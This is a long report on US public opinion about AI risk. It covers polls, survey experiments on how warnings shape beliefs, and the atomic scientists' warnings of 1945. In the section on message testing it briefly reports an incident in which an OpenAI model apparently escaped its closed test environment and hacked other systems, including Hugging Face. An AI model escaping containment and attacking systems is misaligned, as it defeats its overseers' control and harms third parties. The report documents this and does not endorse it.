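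Several serious incidents involving AI agents occurred in the summer of 2026, and in September some leading developers called for a slowdown. Polls taken just afterwards show little change on these general questions. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life was 53% in September, down from 55% in March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster* notes that this was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. However, the three-point rise is no larger than the poll's margin of error. Gottfried and colleagues found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. In a late-September Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, reported by Boston 25 News, 64% said "too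 fast". Opinion was already fairly negative, and the people most likely to be alarmed by new events may have been alarmed beforehand.

### From 4% to 73%: belief in catastrophe

A person can dislike AI, or fear for their job, without thinking that AI could wipe out humanity. Polls about that possibility have produced very different results. The lowest figure comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled 2,444 American adults online in April 2023 and weighted their answers to match the population.

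| Poll | View | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI is the single most likely cause of human extinction | 4% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction caused by AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The same, within 50 years | 22% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | AI could risk the future of humankind | 58% |
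| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Somewhat or very concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | There is a high risk of human extinction due to AI | 33% |

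These figures do not show that belief rose from 4% to 33% in three years, because the 4% comes from a question that made people pick one cause of extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and AI also ranked below climate change, asteroids and pandemics. Someone who thought AI was quite likely to kill everyone, but nuclear war slightly more likely, would not have been counted in the 4%.

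The Reuters/Ipsos questions are much easier to say yes to, because they are about what AI "could" do. Somebody who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly agree. Daily Maverick's *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023), which carries Reuters' own report, says that in May 2023 this 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* adds that 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. In August 2025, according to Government Technology, 58% feared that "AI could risk the future of humankind" and 20% disagreed. The two questions may not be equivalent, since civilisation could collapse without everyone dying, and the three-point difference between the results means little. The polls offer no evidence that more than two years of warnings had made this belief more common. Only 47% in the 2025 poll said that AI was bad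 for humanity, so at least 11% of respondents feared that it could put humankind's future at risk but did not call it bad.

Fewer people call extinction from AI likely when the question sets a time limit. In a YouGov poll with no time limit, 17% called it very likely and another 27% somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities, partly to check that poll, asked about the next 10 years, and only 9% thought extinction was at least moderately likely.

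The choice of which answers count as belief matters as much. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll of 2,064 adults. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the results: 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together these groups make up 63%, which is 30 points above the 33% who told ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos a few weeks later that the risk of extinction was high. Without the moderate answers, the share falls to 37%, which is no longer a majority and is close to the later poll's result.

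The word "concern" in Quinnipiac's question is even vaguer. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents who say they are concerned about extinction may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they lie awake over it. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's report on the September poll of 1,202 people, *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, divides the 73% into 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned.

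Many of these opinions are also loosely held. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults. In it, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24% must have called both likely. A person could reasonably call two rival possibilities "somewhat likely", but someone with settled views would probably have favoured one.

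Catastrophic risk is still not what worries people most. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in the October 2026 poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% that inequality would increase. Extinction ranked below all of these. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

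Party politics may have changed which voters see AI as a threat to humanity. In May 2023, about 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 thought AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. In October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The questions differed, so the size of the reversal is uncertain, but the wording does not easily explain why the order changed. By 2026 Trump was president and had called warnings about AI a "hoax", which gave his supporters a reason to doubt them.

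### Worried, but how much does it matter to them?

Salience is harder to measure than belief, because asking people about AI temporarily makes the subject seem more important to them. Rethink Priorities tried to avoid this problem in 2023 by asking how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that same spring, 61% said that AI could threaten civilisation.

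The 2018 baseline survey, which covered 15 global risks, had found something similar. Respondents gave harmful consequences of AI an average likelihood of 45%, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest, while cyber attacks and natural disasters scored close to 70%. Only climate change scored lower than AI for expected impact.

AI has gained attention since then. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, which is a large audience for a developer warning. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share thought the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation.

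In these ratings, respondents could call as many AI policy goals important as they liked. To measure how important AI is to people relative to other issues, a survey would have to ask them to choose between AI and inflation, health care or immigration. The eight-in-ten figure therefore does not show how many people consider AI a leading issue.

When AI came up in the 2026 midterm election campaigns, it was often because of data centres. Birnbaum, in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, described their construction as one of the most potent AI-related battles in the campaigns. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Of the opponents, who were offered three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. People can see the effect on local power bills, and a council can vote on a planning application.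 Concern about AI can therefore gain political force from harms that were not the main subject of the developers' best-known warnings.

### Whom people trust

Respondents to the 2018 survey also rated their confidence in various organisations to develop AI in the public interest. University researchers and the US military scored highest. Technology companies as a group scored a little lower, level with "a non-profit (e.g., OpenAI)", and Facebook came last.

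Public trust in companies on AI is now low. Gallup found in 2026 that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but still slightly above 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Gallup asked about businesses in general. Quinnipiac asked about the leaders of AI companies in September 2026, and 74% of respondents said they trusted them very little or not at all. The trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) show that in both 2025 and 2026 only 5% thought people or organisations that represented their interests were leading AI development. The share who said their interests were not represented rose from 37% to 47%, as fewer people said they knew too little to judge.

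The figures on risk are hard to interpret because distrust of AI executives may be either a cause or a result of fearing AI. People would give pollsters the same answers in both cases.

Many people do not trust the government to manage AI either. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten people trusted neither party on AI, nearly two in ten trusted both equally, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Yet large majorities want rules. The September release of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Respondents were told that such standards might slow development, so the result is stronger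 evidence of support than if the question had mentioned no drawback.

Support for slowing down is weaker and depends on the wording. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed it, after respondents read a neutral text that mentioned technology leaders on both sides. YouGov had found 58% to 61% in favour, using versions of the question that mostly left out the opposing view. In September 2026, 48% told Public First that AI development should pause and 31% that it should continue. That same month, 55% told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad one. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the United States needed it to compete and must develop it faster than China. Some people must therefore want both to slow AI down and to develop it faster than China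 does, but pollsters have not asked them to choose between the two.

### Job loss: a warning and its timeline

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The warning is a good test because it was specific, came from a prominent developer and concerned a harm that pollsters were already asking about.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, soon echoed Amodei, predicting that AI would automate most of the tasks that white-collar workers do within 12 to 18 months (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). In early 2026 Amodei added that the disruption would be "unusually painful".

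| Date | Warnings, news and use | Answers about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 33% of adults have used a chatbot (Pew) | 64% expect AI to mean fewer US jobs over 20 years (Pew) |
| April 2025 | 37% have used AI to research a topic (Quinnipiac) | 56% expect fewer job opportunities; 21% of workers fear for their own job (Quinnipiac) |
| May 2025 | Amodei warns about entry-level office jobs | |
| August 2025 | Latest unemployment rate is 4.2% | 71% are concerned that AI will put too many people out of work permanently (Reuters/Ipsos) |
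| Early 2026 | Amodei predicts "unusually painful" disruption; 49% use chatbots (Pew) | |
| March 2026 | 51% have used AI to research a topic (Quinnipiac); unemployment is 4.3% | 70% expect fewer job opportunities; 30% of workers fear for their own job (Quinnipiac) |
| By mid-April 2026 | Block and Snap have begun mass layoffs tied to AI | |
| June 2026 | | 71% expect fewer US jobs over 20 years (Pew) |

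The belief that AI would reduce jobs predates Amodei's warning, so he did not create it. Pew found a year earlier that a majority expected fewer jobs, and before 2025 Gallup had found that 75% expected fewer over the next 10 years. In the 2018 survey, 49% disagreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, and 27% agreed.

The belief became more common after he spoke. Quinnipiac's figure rose by 14 points, Pew's by seven and Gallup's by six (from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026). The three polls used different time spans and answer options, so their agreement on the direction is more informative than the size of any one change. But each series has only one reading before the warning and one after, about a year or more apart. The rise could have come within a week of the warning, or the following winter, when companies announced layoffs. The August 2025 poll falls between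 those readings, but it cannot fill the gap because its question was a different one, whether people were concerned about permanent job loss (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025).

Over the same months, many more people began using AI themselves. An office worker who sees a chatbot draft in seconds a report that used to take an afternoon may reach the same conclusion as Amodei without having heard of him. Opinion changed most among adults under 30, with Pew's figure rising from 61% to 73% and Gallup's from 62% to 75%. That fits a warning about entry-level jobs, but it also fits young adults' own experience, since they use AI more than their elders and are looking for first jobs. Gallup also found a rise of nine points among people aged 45 to 59. If the public had absorbed the specifics of the warning, office workers might have become more pessimistic than others,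 yet in March 2026 white-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to expect fewer opportunities (71% and 73%).

The record helps rule out mass unemployment as a cause of people's expectation that AI would eliminate jobs. Lange and Alper, reporting the August 2025 poll for Reuters, saw few signs of mass unemployment in the national figures. The following March, employers added 178,000 jobs. Angelo also cites a February 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research study in which the vast majority of about 6,000 executives had seen little impact from AI on their operations. People were forecasting losses that had not yet appeared in the national data, so they must have relied on news reports, warnings, or what they saw at their own workplaces.

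People worried much less about their own jobs. In March 2026, 70% of adults expected fewer opportunities for people in general, but only 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. That was up from 21% in April 2025 and 24% in May 2023. In September, CBS News found that more workers expected AI to make their work easier than harder, even though they tended to think it would reduce the number of jobs.

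The warnings drew criticism from within the industry. In April 2026 OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that extreme predictions had not come true. He spoke days after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect's manifesto concerned human extinction, not jobs. Angelo thought the forecasts might help justify AI companies' valuations but had also contributed to a backlash, citing an NBC News poll in which 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Neither Lehane nor Angelo offered a measurement that separates the effect of the rhetoric from that of the technology. The rhetoric on jobs seems to explain at most part of the hostility, because overall concern in Pew's surveys had jumped two years before Amodei's warning. It more plausibly explains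 the later rise among the young.

In August 2025, 61% of respondents to an Ipsos poll said the government should regulate AI to ensure economic stability. By September 2026, politicians as far apart as Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon were calling for federal action on AI, but The Straits Times reported that little had come of it. Trump favoured fast development, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November. Sixteen months after Amodei's warning, the federal government had done little to prepare for job losses, and most Americans expected AI to cost jobs, as most had before he gave it.

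## What warnings do to beliefs in experiments

Polls taken before and after Amodei's warning about jobs could not separate its effect from the effects of layoffs, news stories and people's own use of chatbots. A survey experiment can isolate a warning's effect because researchers randomly choose who reads it. If the groups are large, those who read the warning and those who don't will include about the same share of optimists, heavy chatbot users and people who have just lost a job, so these factors are unlikely to explain a gap between the groups' answers.

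### Reading an effect size

Suppose half of the 2,000 people in an experiment read five headlines about AI wiping out humanity, and everyone then rates from 1 to 5 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The readers average 3.28 and the others 3.00, so the effect is 0.28 points. The effect would be the same if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one point, or if 14 moved up two, and the rest did not move. Nobody can tell which readers moved, because nobody knows how each would have answered without the headlines.

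To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread. If the standard deviation here is 1.1 points, the difference of 0.28 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. By a common convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small and 0.5 is medium. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With 50 people in each group, the margin would be about 0.43 points, and chance could easily explain it.

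Even a precise estimate usually describes the effect of reading a warning once. Outside the survey, a rival company may dispute a warning the same evening, or people may hear it every week for a year, so the estimate could overstate or understate the effect of a real warning. Researchers also can't tell how long the effect lasts unless they question the participants again later.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

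Critics of extinction warnings often argue that they distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

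In each experiment, one group saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. A second group saw five about AI's present dangers, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, the outcome. "Likelihood" was the chance of it happening within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it did. The first experiment measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in the second experiment and used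 all three measures in the third.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harms changed less consistently:

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
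| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by luck alone, so the table gives p-values they adjusted for the number of tests.

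If extinction headlines distracted people, the changes should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one of those is significant. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms, narrowly misses significance and is the best evidence for the critics. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the estimate was +0.11 points and the figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points. This rules out another drop of 0.42 points, but not a very small one.

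People in all groups rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing present harms, but they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a University of Zurich press release about the research, Gilardi said that respondents were "much more worried about present risks", which matches their ratings of likelihood and capability but not of impact.

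Ratings are also a weak test of distraction, because someone can give both kinds of harm a 9, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a legislature can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, accepts that the experiments are evidence against individuals becoming distracted, but says they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

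Events in 2023 give a rough check on whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI's more immediate harms. That spring, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, and hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction. In August, the Ford Foundation granted $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. The US executive order on AI that October also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were more common after the spring than in the months before it.

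The British government's AI Safety Summit that November is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said other national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. The evidence as a whole doesn't show how much attention or money present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction, but it does make it unlikely that the warnings of 2023 caused an immediate collapse in either.

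### Longer messages

Very short messages have had small effects. In an experiment that Bingaman and colleagues published in 2021, 58% of people who received no message supported developing AI, compared with 55% of those who read one sentence saying that AI brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity".

A later American experiment used longer texts. In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 people. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, while a control group read only a definition. Both articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, public safety and education. The article people read influenced their beliefs about AI and their support for developing it. The experiment concerned everyday harms rather than extinction.

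*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared what an audience believed before and after hearing about an hour of argument about human extinction from AI, at a public event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

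For the main question, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the likelihood that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies continued largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

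Participants who said they were less familiar with the subject tended to raise their estimates more. Of the 15 who said they had previously heard "a little" about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, with an average rise of 12 percentage points. Among the 32 who had heard "a great deal", the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much people thought they had known.

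The Harvard audience was far from typical. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. Agreement at Harvard had little room to rise and reached 96%, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

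There was also no control group. That matters less than it would in a poll taken a year after a warning, because little else could have changed people's minds within the hour. But a control group that attended a talk on another subject would have shown how much answers change when people are asked twice. Attendees may also have felt that they were expected to be more worried after the talk, even though they answered anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. Kestin and Soares mention the self-selection and the social pressure. Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, so someone without a stake in the result would need to repeat the study. At most, the event shows that a long argument can persuade interested newcomers for an evening.

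### Which harms make people want to act

A message can change what people believe about extinction without making them want to do anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high score. Each respondent saw every message about three times on average, enough to rank all 18 across the sample.

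Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one can affect a theme's rank. For example, one message about AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health.

A ranking shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. People might click on the top message of the 18 and do nothing more, and even the last might persuade some people. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar problem in their focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected political action with the risk to their own job, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

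Trippenbach and colleagues say extinction did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience. The ranking does not test these explanations, and the first doesn't fit well with Hoes and Gilardi's results. In their two large experiments, extinction headlines made participants more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues expect most people to dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". People may find such a message credible but not know what they could do about the danger.

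The paper does cite evidence about how important people consider AI. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as an important problem.

Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand rules that would reduce the most severe AI risks, and they propose appealing to everyday concerns to build that demand. They share the fear of extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail, but they were also looking for support for a campaign strategy. That strategy may not produce the rules they want, because voters who are angry about jobs may demand retraining or a tax on robots, neither of which would make a dangerous AI system safer.

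A British trial points in the same direction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment from March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a group that studies social movements. The group recorded its plans before collecting data, then randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms. Reading about human extinction did least to make people willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The group's director had applied for funding for such experiments under the title *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, so this evidence also comes from people who want to help campaigners. Random assignment makes the trial a stronger test than a ranking, but it still measured willingness to act rather than action.

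### Whether it matters who gives the warning

No published experiment appears to have attributed the same warning about advanced AI to different speakers, such as a company leader, an employee who has just resigned and an independent scientist. It is therefore unclear whether people find a speaker more or less believable when that speaker builds the product.

The closest test used messages about AI's effects on the environment, which researchers attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. The source made very little difference, and negative messages increased support for regulation in both cases. But neither messenger sells AI, so the result doesn't show how people react to a messenger who does.

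*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a study in which AI experts each read one of four randomly assigned texts: one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; Bill Joy's well-known warning about other technologies; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; or an ordinary *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. The study can compare the texts as wholes, but it cannot isolate the effect of the author because each author made a different argument.

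Surveys suggest that people who build AI have a credibility problem. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that people viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. That might make people distrust AI scientists, but it could equally make a warning from them sound plausible, since the warning would confirm what many people already suspect. Many people are also suspicious of rules that the industry proposes. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 US adults, 43% said that regulations drafted by the industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% said they were mainly meant to protect the public.

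Engagious, a firm that tests messages with focus groups, came closest to testing company leaders' warnings directly. It held dial tests, in which conservative and liberal men and women continuously recorded their reactions as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not say who commissioned the work.

In the first round, in late July 2026, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment and hacked others, including the company Hugging Face. Most participants had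 not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect".

If that is right, an actual incident persuades people who are unmoved by a warning from the industry, much as Birkland's work on focusing events would suggest. But the comparison is weak. Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other things between the rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanizing, and it acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. The first script also listed names, while the second told a story, so the test does not show how well the same story would have worked if Amodei had told it.

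The policy finding was less expected. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The final list included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for crises. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" in general than of specific rules. If people want such rules anyway, a warning that fails to convince them of the danger may not set its supporters back much. Warnings also have less to add, because the public already supports the rules.

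In August 2026 remarks quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but denied that warnings by him or other company leaders were the main cause. He blamed a "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry that goes back decades. Polls do show widespread distrust, but Amodei has an obvious interest in this explanation, and no experiment has exposed people to years of repeated warnings from the same few people.

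### From belief to demands for policy

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*) tested whether messages about automation and AI change what people want from politicians. They ran a pre-registered experiment with 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, except for a control group, which read nothing. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The balanced statement combined the two.

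Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they paid closer attention than most newspaper readers do. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three online petitions.

| Change compared with the control group, in percentage points | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
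|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic statement | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |
| Balanced statement | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic statement | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention from 64% to about 71%. Its effect on concern about job losses came mostly from people who had been optimistic about the technology. But only about 3% of all participants later signed a petition on Change.org, and Battiston and colleagues could not trace those signatures back to the statements.

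All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. Reading about the subject may have made people more willing to select policies from a list, whatever the statement said.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less likely to mobilise, which they think helps explain why parties avoid the subject. Their evidence comes from the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement, which most resembles a warning, did not significantly change willingness to sign. It also included a politician's promise to act, so its effect on demand for intervention may partly come from that promise.

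A second survey about two months later reached 2,991 of the participants. The groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in support for any specific policy. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had fallen, which may have made participants forget a short text about automation. The follow-up was also small enough that it could have missed a remaining effect of two or three points. Still, the effect of one careful reading had mostly or entirely disappeared by the new year. Developers repeat their warnings and news outlets carry them for months, which might make the effects last longer, but this experiment can't show whether it does because participants read the text only once.

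## The atomic scientists, 1945 to 1963

Experiments on warnings usually last a few minutes. The physicists and chemists who built the atomic bomb warned about it for nearly two decades, first in secret papers for the US government and then in magazines, books and petitions.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, started earlier than the rest, and people have cited him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced its risk. Katja Grace examined that claim in a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions, which nobody had separately vetted. Szilard secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934. It isn't clear whether he wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, and the patent did neither. He later persuaded other physicists to withhold sensitive results, but this largely ended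 when Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France declined to suppress a paper, and several powers then started weapons programmes. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that atomic weapons were feasible. This led to an advisory committee, which does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

### Secret warnings before Hiroshima

By May 1945 Germany had surrendered, and scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had largely finished their part of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. This left them time to argue about what the bomb would be used for. Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey went to see James Byrnes, who would soon be secretary of state. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, they came away frustrated, because Byrnes saw the bomb as a way to satisfy Congress and intimidate Stalin.

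On 11 June a committee of seven Chicago scientists, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, finished a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. Scientists in Britain, France, Germany and Russia already understood the basic physics, and a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium. Having more bombs than a rival would not make American cities safe, because a rival that feared being outgunned might strike first. The committee therefore looked to an international agreement with real inspection for protection. The only alternative it knew of was to disperse the country's major cities and essential industries.

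Franck and colleagues thought a surprise attack on Japan would make such an agreement much harder to reach, because other countries would not trust a nation that had built the weapon in secret and used it without warning. They proposed demonstrating the weapon to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island. If the government thought an agreement unlikely, they advised against even an early demonstration, because it would start the arms race sooner.

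They forecast the arms race well. They expected other countries to need three or four years to make up the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. But they were wrong to think that the American public, after learning what such weapons could do, would certainly support all attempts to prevent their use. In a *Fortune* poll released in November 1945 and reprinted in *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946), 54% said the United States had been right to drop the two bombs on cities, and another 23% would have quickly dropped many more before Japan had a chance to surrender. Only 14% would have preferred a demonstration first, and fewer than 5% would not have used the bomb at all. However, people gave these answers after a victory, which probably made the attacks easier to approve of.

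Few people read the report in time. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide falsely told him that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was out of town. Franck gave it to an assistant. The physicist Arthur Compton attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb might save. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report.

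The advice came late in any case. Stimson chaired the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials who advised on how to use the bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested a demonstration to the committee on 31 May. Others objected that the bomb might fail, or that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area. On 6 June, five days before Franck and colleagues finished writing, Stimson told President Truman that the committee recommended an attack as soon as possible and without warning.

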